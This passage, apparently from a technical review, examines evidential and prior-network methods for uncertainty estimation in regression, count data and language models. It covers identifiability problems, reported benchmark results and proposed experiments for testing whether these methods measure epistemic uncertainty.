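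### Experiments that would settle it

To test detection, experimenters would give a prior network and a plain classifier the same architecture and the same unfamiliar training images. They would train the classifier to give every class equal probability on those images. They would repeat this with several unfamiliar training sets and test each network on every collection it had not seen, including collections similar to the familiar data, such as CIFAR-10 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. They would fix the uncertainty score in advance and report the worst collection as well as the average, since the average hides failures like the 57.8% result.

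Testing the values themselves requires a fixed threshold. With ten classes and s = 100, the training targets have a precision of 110 for familiar inputs and 10 for unfamiliar ones, so an engineer could set the threshold at about 33, midway between them on a logarithmic scale, before seeing any test data. If the network has learned its targets, this threshold should work for every new collection. On ImageNet, s would have to be far larger than 100, because a flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes already has a precision of 1,000. Passing this test would show that the outputs match the training targets on new data. The sample-size experiment with separate sets of CIFAR-10 images would still be needed to show whether the outputs measure a lack of knowledge.

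Kopetzki and colleagues' attacks on the uncertainty still need to be tried on a prior network that has learned wide targets. If the joint success rate stayed near 0.25 when the attack aimed at mutual information itself, the precision would be a real obstacle to an attacker. If it rose to 0.5, the 2019 result would reflect the weakness of the attack used then.

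## Regression, counts and sequences: does the method carry over?

Prior networks and the evidence methods were first developed for classification, and their formulas rely on properties of the simplex that other outputs lack. Researchers have since adapted them to regression (such as predicting the distance to a wall), counts (the number of bicycles people will rent) and sequences (the next word of a sentence). In regression, two networks can make identical predictions but give different estimates of how much of their uncertainty is epistemic.

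### What replaces the Dirichlet and the flat target

A probabilistic regression network usually outputs a normal distribution for the target y, with mean μ and variance σ². A second-order distribution then covers pairs (μ, σ²) instead of points on the simplex. The Dirichlet is the conjugate prior for class labels, so most researchers replace it with the conjugate prior for normal data. This is the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution when the target is a single number. When the target is a vector, it is the Normal-Wishart distribution, which covers the mean and the inverse of the covariance matrix.

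The flat Dirichlet has no direct counterpart in regression. The simplex has a finite size, so a constant density over it can integrate to one. The mean of a normal distribution can be any real number, and a constant density over an infinite line has an infinite total, so it is an improper prior, not a probability distribution. A designer can limit the range to between −100 and 100, but then the prior depends on the unit. It allows distances up to 100 metres if the data are in metres, but only one metre if they are in centimetres. For the standard deviation σ, the prior also depends on whether the designer spreads the density evenly over σ, σ² or ln σ.

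In regression, variance also has a unit, which is square metres for a depth estimate. An error of one metre is large for a wall two metres away but small for a car fifty metres away. Mutual information has no unit, so the two measures can rank the same inputs differently.

### Regression prior networks

*Regression Prior Networks* trains with the reverse KL divergence, as the 2019 classifier does, using a sharp target for familiar inputs and a vague one for OOD inputs. The network outputs the parameters of a Normal-Wishart distribution. One parameter, κ, acts as the number of imagined observations behind the mean, and another does the same for the covariance. Averaging over this distribution gives a Student-t distribution for y, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails.

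The target for a training pair (x, y) comes from Bayes' rule with the label counted s times:

target ∝ prior(μ, Λ) · N(y | μ, Λ)ˢ

Here Λ is the inverse covariance. The designer sets s to a large value for familiar inputs and to zero for OOD inputs, so the target for OOD inputs is the prior itself. Since no flat prior exists, Malinin and colleagues use a prior they call semi-informative. It is centred on the average of all training labels, has the same scatter as those labels, and has a tiny strength ε, for example 0.01.

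The choice of ε can change the reported uncertainty about the mean roughly tenfold for an OOD input. Suppose the labels have a variance of 100 overall, but the noise at a given input has a variance of 9. With s = 100 and an input whose average label equals the overall average, the optimal output gives an expected noise variance of 11.0 and a standard deviation of 0.33 for the mean. For an OOD input, the target has a standard deviation of about 1,400 for the mean, and raising ε to 0.1 lowers this to 145.

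The figure of 0.33 does not depend on the number of training examples. The theorem Shen and colleagues proved for Dirichlet losses holds for any likelihood, so the sharpness of a regression prior network is also a constant that the designer chooses.

Malinin and colleagues tested the method on estimating the depth of every pixel in a photograph, using the NYU Depth v2 (indoor scenes) and KITTI (road scenes) datasets. They compared the prior network with an ensemble of five networks, a Normal-Wishart network distilled from that ensemble, and deep evidential regression, which trains without OOD data. On KITTI the typical error was 3.53 metres for the prior network, 3.55 for a single ordinary network, 3.36 for the ensemble and 3.37 for the distilled network.

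The detection results are much less even. In this test the unfamiliar images were photographs of bedrooms. Malinin and colleagues used three scores for epistemic uncertainty: mutual information, the variance of μ, and the average KL divergence between pairs of normal distributions drawn from the network's output, which has no unit. Mutual information has no tractable formula for an ensemble of regression networks, so the table gives the AUROC for the other two scores, in percent:

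| Network | Indoor scenes, pairwise KL | Indoor scenes, variance | Road scenes, pairwise KL | Road scenes, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression prior network | 19.9 | 79.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Distilled ensemble | 80.6 | 77.0 | 86.8 | 4.0 |
| Deep evidential regression | 63.8 | 72.8 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 67.2 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 9.7 |

The ensemble trained on road scenes detected bedrooms as out-of-distribution fairly well by pairwise KL. But its variance, measured in square metres, was almost always lower for bedrooms than for roads, which wrongly suggested that bedrooms were the more familiar input. Malinin and colleagues explain that the networks predict very small depths for bedrooms, and small depths come with small variances.

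The prior network's perfect scores on road scenes are less impressive than they look, because its OOD training data for KITTI were the indoor scenes of NYU, which closely resemble bedrooms. The network trained on indoor scenes used roads as OOD data and failed to flag bedrooms by pairwise KL. The same dependence on OOD data appeared with CIFAR-100. Malinin and colleagues also found these networks hard to train. Increasing the weight of the OOD loss improved detection but reduced depth accuracy. They suspect that the two tasks interfere because depth depends on local detail, while recognising a dataset depends on the whole image.

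### Deep evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, wanted a method that needs no OOD data. Their network has four outputs for each target, γ, ν, α and β, which define a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β) and μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)

This ν is unrelated to the label count ν in the fixed-target formula for classifiers. Amini and colleagues interpret ν as the number of imagined observations behind the mean and α as reflecting those behind the variance. The prediction and the two kinds of uncertainty are

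E[μ] = γ, data variance E[σ²] = β/(α − 1), epistemic variance Var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the data variance divided by ν, just as the squared standard error of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of measurements.

The loss has two terms. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the label under the Student-t distribution that results from averaging over μ and σ². This distribution has 2α degrees of freedom, centre γ and squared width β(1 + ν)/(να). The second term penalises evidence in proportion to the error:

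L = −ln St(y) + λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

Amini and colleagues first considered the KL penalty that evidential classifiers use, but a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution with zero evidence is improper, so the divergence to it is undefined. Replacing zero with a small ε made the results extremely sensitive to ε. Penalising evidence for every wrong answer, as in classification, is also impossible because a continuous target has infinitely many wrong answers.

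On nine small benchmark datasets, deep evidential regression matched or beat dropout and ensembles on likelihood, and on the first of them it took 0.85 milliseconds per prediction against 3.35 for an ensemble. For depth estimation on NYU, its calibration error was 0.033, against 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its uncertainty also rose on outdoor driving photographs and on images with adversarial noise. Malinin and colleagues were sceptical, pointing out that a network that fits its training data perfectly has no error and so is not penalised for any amount of evidence.

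The loss is still in use. *Trust It or Not* (2026) applies it to the three coordinates of each point in a 3D reconstruction, treating the coordinates as independent. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to perturbations, describes the existing research on targets with several correlated components as limited.

### Four parameters from three numbers

The Student-t distribution has only three parameters: a centre, a width and a number of degrees of freedom. The network has four outputs, so the labels cannot determine all of them. Fix γ and α, and the likelihood depends on ν and β only through

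c = β(1 + 1/ν)

Any pair with the same c fits every dataset equally well. With α = 3 and c = 2, these three outputs produce exactly the same Student-t distribution:

| ν | β | Data variance | Epistemic variance | Mutual information (nats) | Penalty factor 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 23 |

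The total variance is 1 in every row. The share attributed to ignorance is 91% for the first network and 9% for the last, with the rest attributed to noise, but no amount of data can distinguish between the two networks. Cross-entropy also leaves the precision of a Dirichlet undetermined in classification.

The evidence penalty does favour some rows over others, but for a bad reason. Whenever labels are noisy, the error is not zero, so moving along the curve towards ν = 0 always lowers the penalty and therefore the loss. In that limit the data variance goes to zero and the epistemic variance makes up the whole total. Perfect optimisation would therefore give zero data variance even for a noisy process that had been thoroughly measured.

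The sensitivity to ε that Amini and colleagues found has the same source. The likelihood does not determine ν, so a KL penalty alone would set it, and for small ε the resulting ν is proportional to ε.

In their 2024 study of evidential methods, Jürgens and colleagues prove that different second-order distributions can give the same prediction, for both the Dirichlet and the Normal-Inverse-Gamma. The physics paper *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) also notes this degeneracy when it introduces evidential regression.

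### Why the method works anyway

In the experiments of Amini and colleagues, uncertainty did rise away from the training data, which a loss with no minimum would not explain. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, looked for the cause by repeating the method's original toy experiment 50 times. In that experiment, the labels are x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the 1,000 training inputs lie between −4 and 4.

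They found that ν reflects how quickly the network learned each region. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the early predictions are worst. As the fit improves, this push weakens and ν stays near the value it has reached, so the errors of the first few epochs mostly determine its final value. Inputs that are hard to fit at first therefore end up with high "epistemic" uncertainty, even if the final fit is excellent.

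ν does not collapse to zero because the optimiser is busy with something else. Early in training, the width of the Student-t distribution has to grow to cover large errors, and then shrink towards the noise level. Both ν and β affect the width, so the optimiser changes them together and reaches the curve of equally good fits only late. By then the errors are small and the pull towards ν = 0 is weak. When Meinert and colleagues attached a similar penalty to a loss without this entanglement, ν fell to zero within machine precision.

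The data uncertainty was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 when the true noise was 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues proposed using it for data uncertainty and 1/√ν for epistemic uncertainty. They also divided the error in the penalty by the width, because large errors in noisy regions would otherwise lower ν and cause noise to be counted as epistemic uncertainty.

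On depth estimation, these new definitions did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. The original epistemic score was almost the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, and 1/√ν was less useful. Meinert and colleagues then trained an ordinary network that outputs just a mean and a standard deviation. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training steps. After 45,000 steps, it was less well calibrated but better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. This suggests that much of the success of evidential regression comes from the predicted width, which ordinary networks of this kind have produced since Nix and Weigend proposed them in 1994.

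Meinert and colleagues concede that they "cannot fundamentally fix the underlying issue". They still consider the method valuable where a high score only sends a case to a person, because it needs no OOD data. They also suggest that learning speed could indicate how much data supports a prediction. Their toy experiments don't settle this, since a region can be slow to learn because the function is steep there, as x³ is near the ends of the range, rather than because data are scarce.

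Evidential regression shares a training problem with evidential classifiers. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) identifies a region of high uncertainty where a sample's gradient shrinks to zero, so the network stops learning from the inputs it is least certain about. The paper adds a term to the loss to restore the gradient.

### Counts are identifiable but still not epistemic

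For counts, such as the number of calls a switchboard receives in an hour, the standard model is a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate. Its conjugate distribution is the Gamma distribution, with a shape a and an inverse scale b. Averaging over the Gamma gives a negative binomial distribution, which also has two parameters. Jürgens and colleagues prove that different pairs of a and b give different negative binomials, so the labels can determine both parameters.

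They argue that the reported uncertainty is arbitrary even so, because training returns the Gamma that gives the best negative binomial fit. That fit describes how much the counts vary. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, while the negative binomial has the variance

a/b + a/b²

The second part is the variance of the rate under the Gamma. Suppose the calls received at a given hour follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 10 and variance 20, perhaps because some days are busier for reasons the network does not observe. The best fit is a = 10 and b = 1, which gives the rate a standard deviation of 3.2. Training on ten million hours would give the same 3.2. If the calls follow a Poisson distribution, the fitted uncertainty about the rate goes to zero, even if the network was trained on only a few dozen hours and the fit matched that small sample by luck. The variance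 is therefore identifiable, but it measures variation in the counts beyond Poisson.

### One recipe for many output types

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, avoid taking the amount of evidence from the likelihood. They extend the Posterior Network from classes to any output in the exponential family, a large group of distributions that includes the categorical, normal and Poisson. Every member has a conjugate prior with two kinds of parameters. One, χ, is the average of certain summaries of the data, such as y and y² for a normal distribution. The other, n, is the number of observations behind that average. Bayes' rule then becomes a weighted average:

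χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + n(x) · χ(x)) / (n_prior + n(x)) and n_post = n_prior + n(x)

As in the Posterior Network, n(x) is a density in the encoder's latent space times a fixed budget, but here a single density covers all classes. A linear layer computes χ(x) from the same latent vector. For a normal target, the method ties the two strengths of the Normal-Inverse-Gamma by setting ν = 2α = n, which removes the ambiguous direction.

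Charpentier and colleagues prove that, for an encoder built with ReLU units and under mild conditions, n(x) goes to zero as an input moves infinitely far from the training data in almost any direction, so the output returns to the prior. They use a flat Dirichlet prior for classes and a Gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1 for counts. For regression they use χ = (0, 100) with n = 1, which means a label near zero with a variance of about 100. The resulting predictive distribution puts half of its probability within 14 units of zero, whatever unit the label is measured in.

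The prior for counts is far from neutral, with 95% of its probability on a rate below 3. In the bike-rental data used to test the method, the prediction errors alone are around 50 rentals, so a rate below 3 is a strong assumption, and the network falls back on it when it has no evidence.

The bike-rental test treats winter, spring and autumn as unfamiliar. The table shows the typical prediction error, the calibration error (lower is better) and the detection score for each season, in percent:

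| Output and method | Prediction error | Calibration error | Winter | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, deep evidential regression | 49.6 | 3.8 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Normal, ensemble | 48.0 | 5.9 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Normal, Natural Posterior Network | 49.9 | 2.0 | 55.0 | 23.3 | 27.8 |
| Poisson, ensemble | 48.2 | 55.3 | 83.9 | 34.2 | 41.3 |
| Poisson, Natural Posterior Network | 51.8 | 31.0 | 85.2 | 37.0 | 42.7 |

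*Natural Posterior Network* reports the best detection in both halves of the table and a large lead over deep evidential regression. However, the output distribution matters more than the method. Switching from normal to Poisson raised winter detection from 55% to 85% but made calibration about fifteen times worse, probably because a Poisson distribution's variance must equal its mean.

Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder keeps only what the task needs, so a network that classifies shapes may miss a change of colour. Their theorem covers only inputs extremely far from the training data, so it does not apply to a shift from summer to spring days. When Shen and colleagues reran the method on photographs, it gave house numbers less uncertainty than familiar images, which shows that it can fail on unfamiliar inputs the theorem does not cover.

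Charpentier and colleagues combine several of these networks into an ensemble by adding up the evidence from all members, as if each had been trained on different data. But the members share one training set, so an ensemble of five counts every example about five times.

### Supplying the missing number

Since the likelihood fixes only three numbers out of four, a repair must get the fourth from another source. In *Regression Prior Networks*, distillation supplies it without any extra assumption. Each ensemble member outputs its own mean and variance, so the student's training data contain both the members' disagreement about the mean and the average noise level. For example, two members that predict 4 and 6, each with variance 1, give the same overall variance of 2 as two members that both predict 5 with variance 2, but the Normal-Wishart distributions that fit the two pairs are very different.

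Physics can also provide the missing number. Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, works on computed tomography, where a simulation can produce many noisy scans of the same object. Wang first trains a network on the Student-t likelihood alone and freezes it. The next step is to pass repeated noisy scans of each training object through the network, measure the variance of its output at every pixel, and train an extra output to predict this variance from one scan. If u is the predicted noise variance and V the total variance, the missing parameters follow by algebra:

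β = (α − 1)u and ν = u/(V − u)

In the earlier example with V = 1, a noise variance of 0.5 gives ν = 1 and β = 1, the middle row of the table. On 30 simulated test objects, the predicted noise variance had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.95 with a reference from 400 repeated scans, and u was below V in at least 98.8% of the pixels, as the algebra requires. The images had only 32 × 32 pixels, and Wang trained the network once.

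Wang is right that a measurement can identify the correct point on the curve, while a penalty merely selects one. But u may be the wrong quantity to measure. It is the variance of the network's output when the scanner noise changes, whereas the Normal-Inverse-Gamma requires the spread of the true pixel value around the prediction. A network that ignored its input would have u = 0 and large errors, and the formula would label all of them epistemic. Wang does not test the epistemic part against any reference.

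Another fix is to have the network predict imaginary data instead of the four parameters. In *ELECTRIC* (2026), also on tomography, the network outputs a number of observations, their average and their scatter, and the conjugate update turns these into γ, ν, α and β. The paper acknowledges that directly predicted parameters need not be a true Bayesian posterior. The update ties ν and α to the same number of observations, which removes the free direction. But if a Student-t likelihood were the only source of information about that number, the number would depend on how heavy the tails are, and perfectly normal noise would imply infinitely many observations, as with counts.

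The choice of prior can affect how much evidence a network reports. Wang (2026), in *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder*, derives the ν that a KL penalty selects when a Normal-Inverse-Gamma describes the hidden variables of a generative model. For a given width and tail shape, the selected ν increases with the distance between the prediction γ and the centre of the prior. A network would therefore report more evidence for an unusual prediction than for an average one, even with no difference in the supporting data. Wang describes the influence of the prior as "compressed rather than eliminated".

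### A Dirichlet for every token

A language model classifies at every step, choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 40,000 can form about 10⁴⁶ sequences, too many for a Dirichlet over whole answers, so researchers place a separate Dirichlet over the vocabulary at each position.

The vocabulary strains the formulas. Evidential classifiers keep every Dirichlet parameter at 1 or above. Wang (2026), in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, points out that the highest probability p such a network can output then satisfies

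p ≤ 1 − (K − 1)/S

where S is the precision. With 40,000 tokens, a probability of 99% requires a precision of about four million. The network has to claim millions of observations for a phrase such as "as well as", whether it has seen the phrase a hundred times or a million.

Adding up the scores for single positions also does not give a score for the whole answer. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one certain that every token in a ten-token code is A and the other certain that every token is B. The mutual information at each position is 0.693 nats, so the sum over ten positions is 6.93. But the mutual information for the whole code is only 0.693 nats, the maximum for two members, because the first token already identifies which member produced the code. Separate Dirichlets at each position do not represent this dependence between tokens.

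*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to existing language models without any training. Its motivation is a problem specific to text, where several next tokens can be right. Asked for the name of a president, LLaMA-2 gave its most likely first token a probability of only 0.377, because it had learned the names of many presidents. Asked about the future of the universe, it gave a high probability to its only hypothesis. A low probability can therefore mean that there are many good answers, and the paper uses the raw logits to distinguish this from a lack of knowledge.

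One method for language models takes the K tokens with the largest logits and uses those logits as Dirichlet parameters. The expected entropy of that Dirichlet is the data uncertainty, and K/Σ(αₖ + 1) is the epistemic uncertainty. This relies on the assumption that larger logits mean the model was trained on more cases like the current one. The two scores reportedly helped in two practical uses.

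The assumption is shaky. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 30 and 28. Their epistemic score is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. They reply that cross-entropy can be rewritten as an evidential loss plus a term that restrains the logits. The rewriting is exact, but the sum does not change when all logits rise by the same amount, so its gradients with respect to the logits always sum to zero. The logits' overall level must come from elsewhere, such as the starting weights, weight decay and the way inputs share weights. That level might correlate with familiarity, but the loss does not ensure this.

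Their Dirichlet also doesn't match the model's prediction. With parameters 20 and 18, its mean is (0.53, 0.47), while the model's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Its expected entropy is 0.68 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69, so it represents a fairly confident prediction as nearly uniform.

### Does the precision count training examples?

Text allows a direct test of whether the Dirichlet's precision follows the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, because a researcher can count the occurrences. Wang's study of next-token prediction trains small networks on *Moby-Dick* or *Emma* to predict the next character from the previous eight. Each network outputs the mean and precision of the Dirichlet separately, so the precision can vary with the count.

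Wang first proves that the usual losses do not train a model to encode how often a context occurred. The total loss is a sum over positions in the text, so a context that occurs 200 times contributes 200 times the average loss of its occurrences. Multiplying a term by 200 does not move its minimum, so two contexts with the same proportions of next characters have the same optimal output, whether they occur twice or 200 times. This is the finite-data version of the fixed target, and it arises without a Dirichlet or a KL penalty.

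Wang's experiment supports this. For the evidential loss, Wang found a rank correlation between precision and count of only 0.02 on *Moby-Dick* and 0.01 on *Emma*, after removing the part that the network's confidence explains. The typical precision was about 22,000 without the KL penalty and 55 with it, almost exactly the 54 of a flat Dirichlet over the 54 characters.

Wang then trained the precision directly on the counts, using the squared error between their logarithms. On contexts whose counts the network had not received as targets, the correlation rose to 0.17 and 0.21. The precision also separated eight-character strings that never occur in training from those that do, with an AUROC of 76%, compared with 49% for the entropy of the prediction. This is the clearest evidence for sequences that a precision can carry information the probabilities lack, and it required 65 extra parameters.

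However, the network had not learned to count. Wang added eight more copies of each of 150 passages to the training text and retrained the network. For contexts that had occurred once, the target for the logarithm of the precision rose by 0.82. The network's output rose by only 0.016 for contexts with a count target and by 0.002 for the rest. Wang concludes that the precision reflects how common strings of that form usually are. A test with random strings supports this, since the network fitted the counts it was given but could not distinguish unseen random strings from seen ones.

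The count did not help identify errors either. Sorting predictions by entropy identified likely mistakes much better than sorting by precision, and when Wang combined the two scores, the best weight for precision was zero. Many errors occur on familiar contexts where several characters are plausible. A different target, the probability that a simple statistical model of the text assigns to the network's prediction, gave a small improvement over entropy alone, though using the statistical model directly worked better still. These results come from two novels and one small architecture. With sixteen characters of context, 97% of the test strings were new and the signal nearly vanished, which suggests the method may work poorly for language models that read thousands of tokens.

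Other groups still use distillation, which Ryabinin and colleagues had already got to converge on machine translation. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies it to large language models. Distilling an ensemble avoids the objection about counts, but it requires several language models as teachers.

### Tests for regression and for language models

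A simple test of any evidential regression network is to train it several times on the same data from different starting weights. If the predictions agree but the split between data and epistemic variance changes from run to run, the split is a product of random variation in training. The Student-t width is the only part of the uncertainty estimate that the labels determine, so an engineer could report it alone until a method passes this test.

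Laboratory data allow a stricter test. Chemists and engineers often measure the same sample repeatedly, and the repeats give the noise variance without any model. An experimenter could train a network on single measurements from 1,000 samples and again from 10,000. The first check would compare its data variance with the variance of the repeats. The second would compare its epistemic variance with the spread of ordinary networks trained on separate sets of each size. A regression prior network with a constant s should fail the second check. A Natural Posterior Network could pass it if its budget grew with the dataset, and distillation from networks trained on resampled data should come closest to matching the spread.

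For language models, Wang notes that existing indexes can return exact counts of a phrase in corpora of a trillion tokens. Researchers could compare these counts with the logit score of Ma and colleagues among predictions of equal entropy. They would then need to repeat Wang's intervention on a larger model, adding passages to its training text and checking whether the score rises only for those passages. A score that passed both tests would measure exposure, but exposure might not predict errors, and it did not in Wang's small networks.
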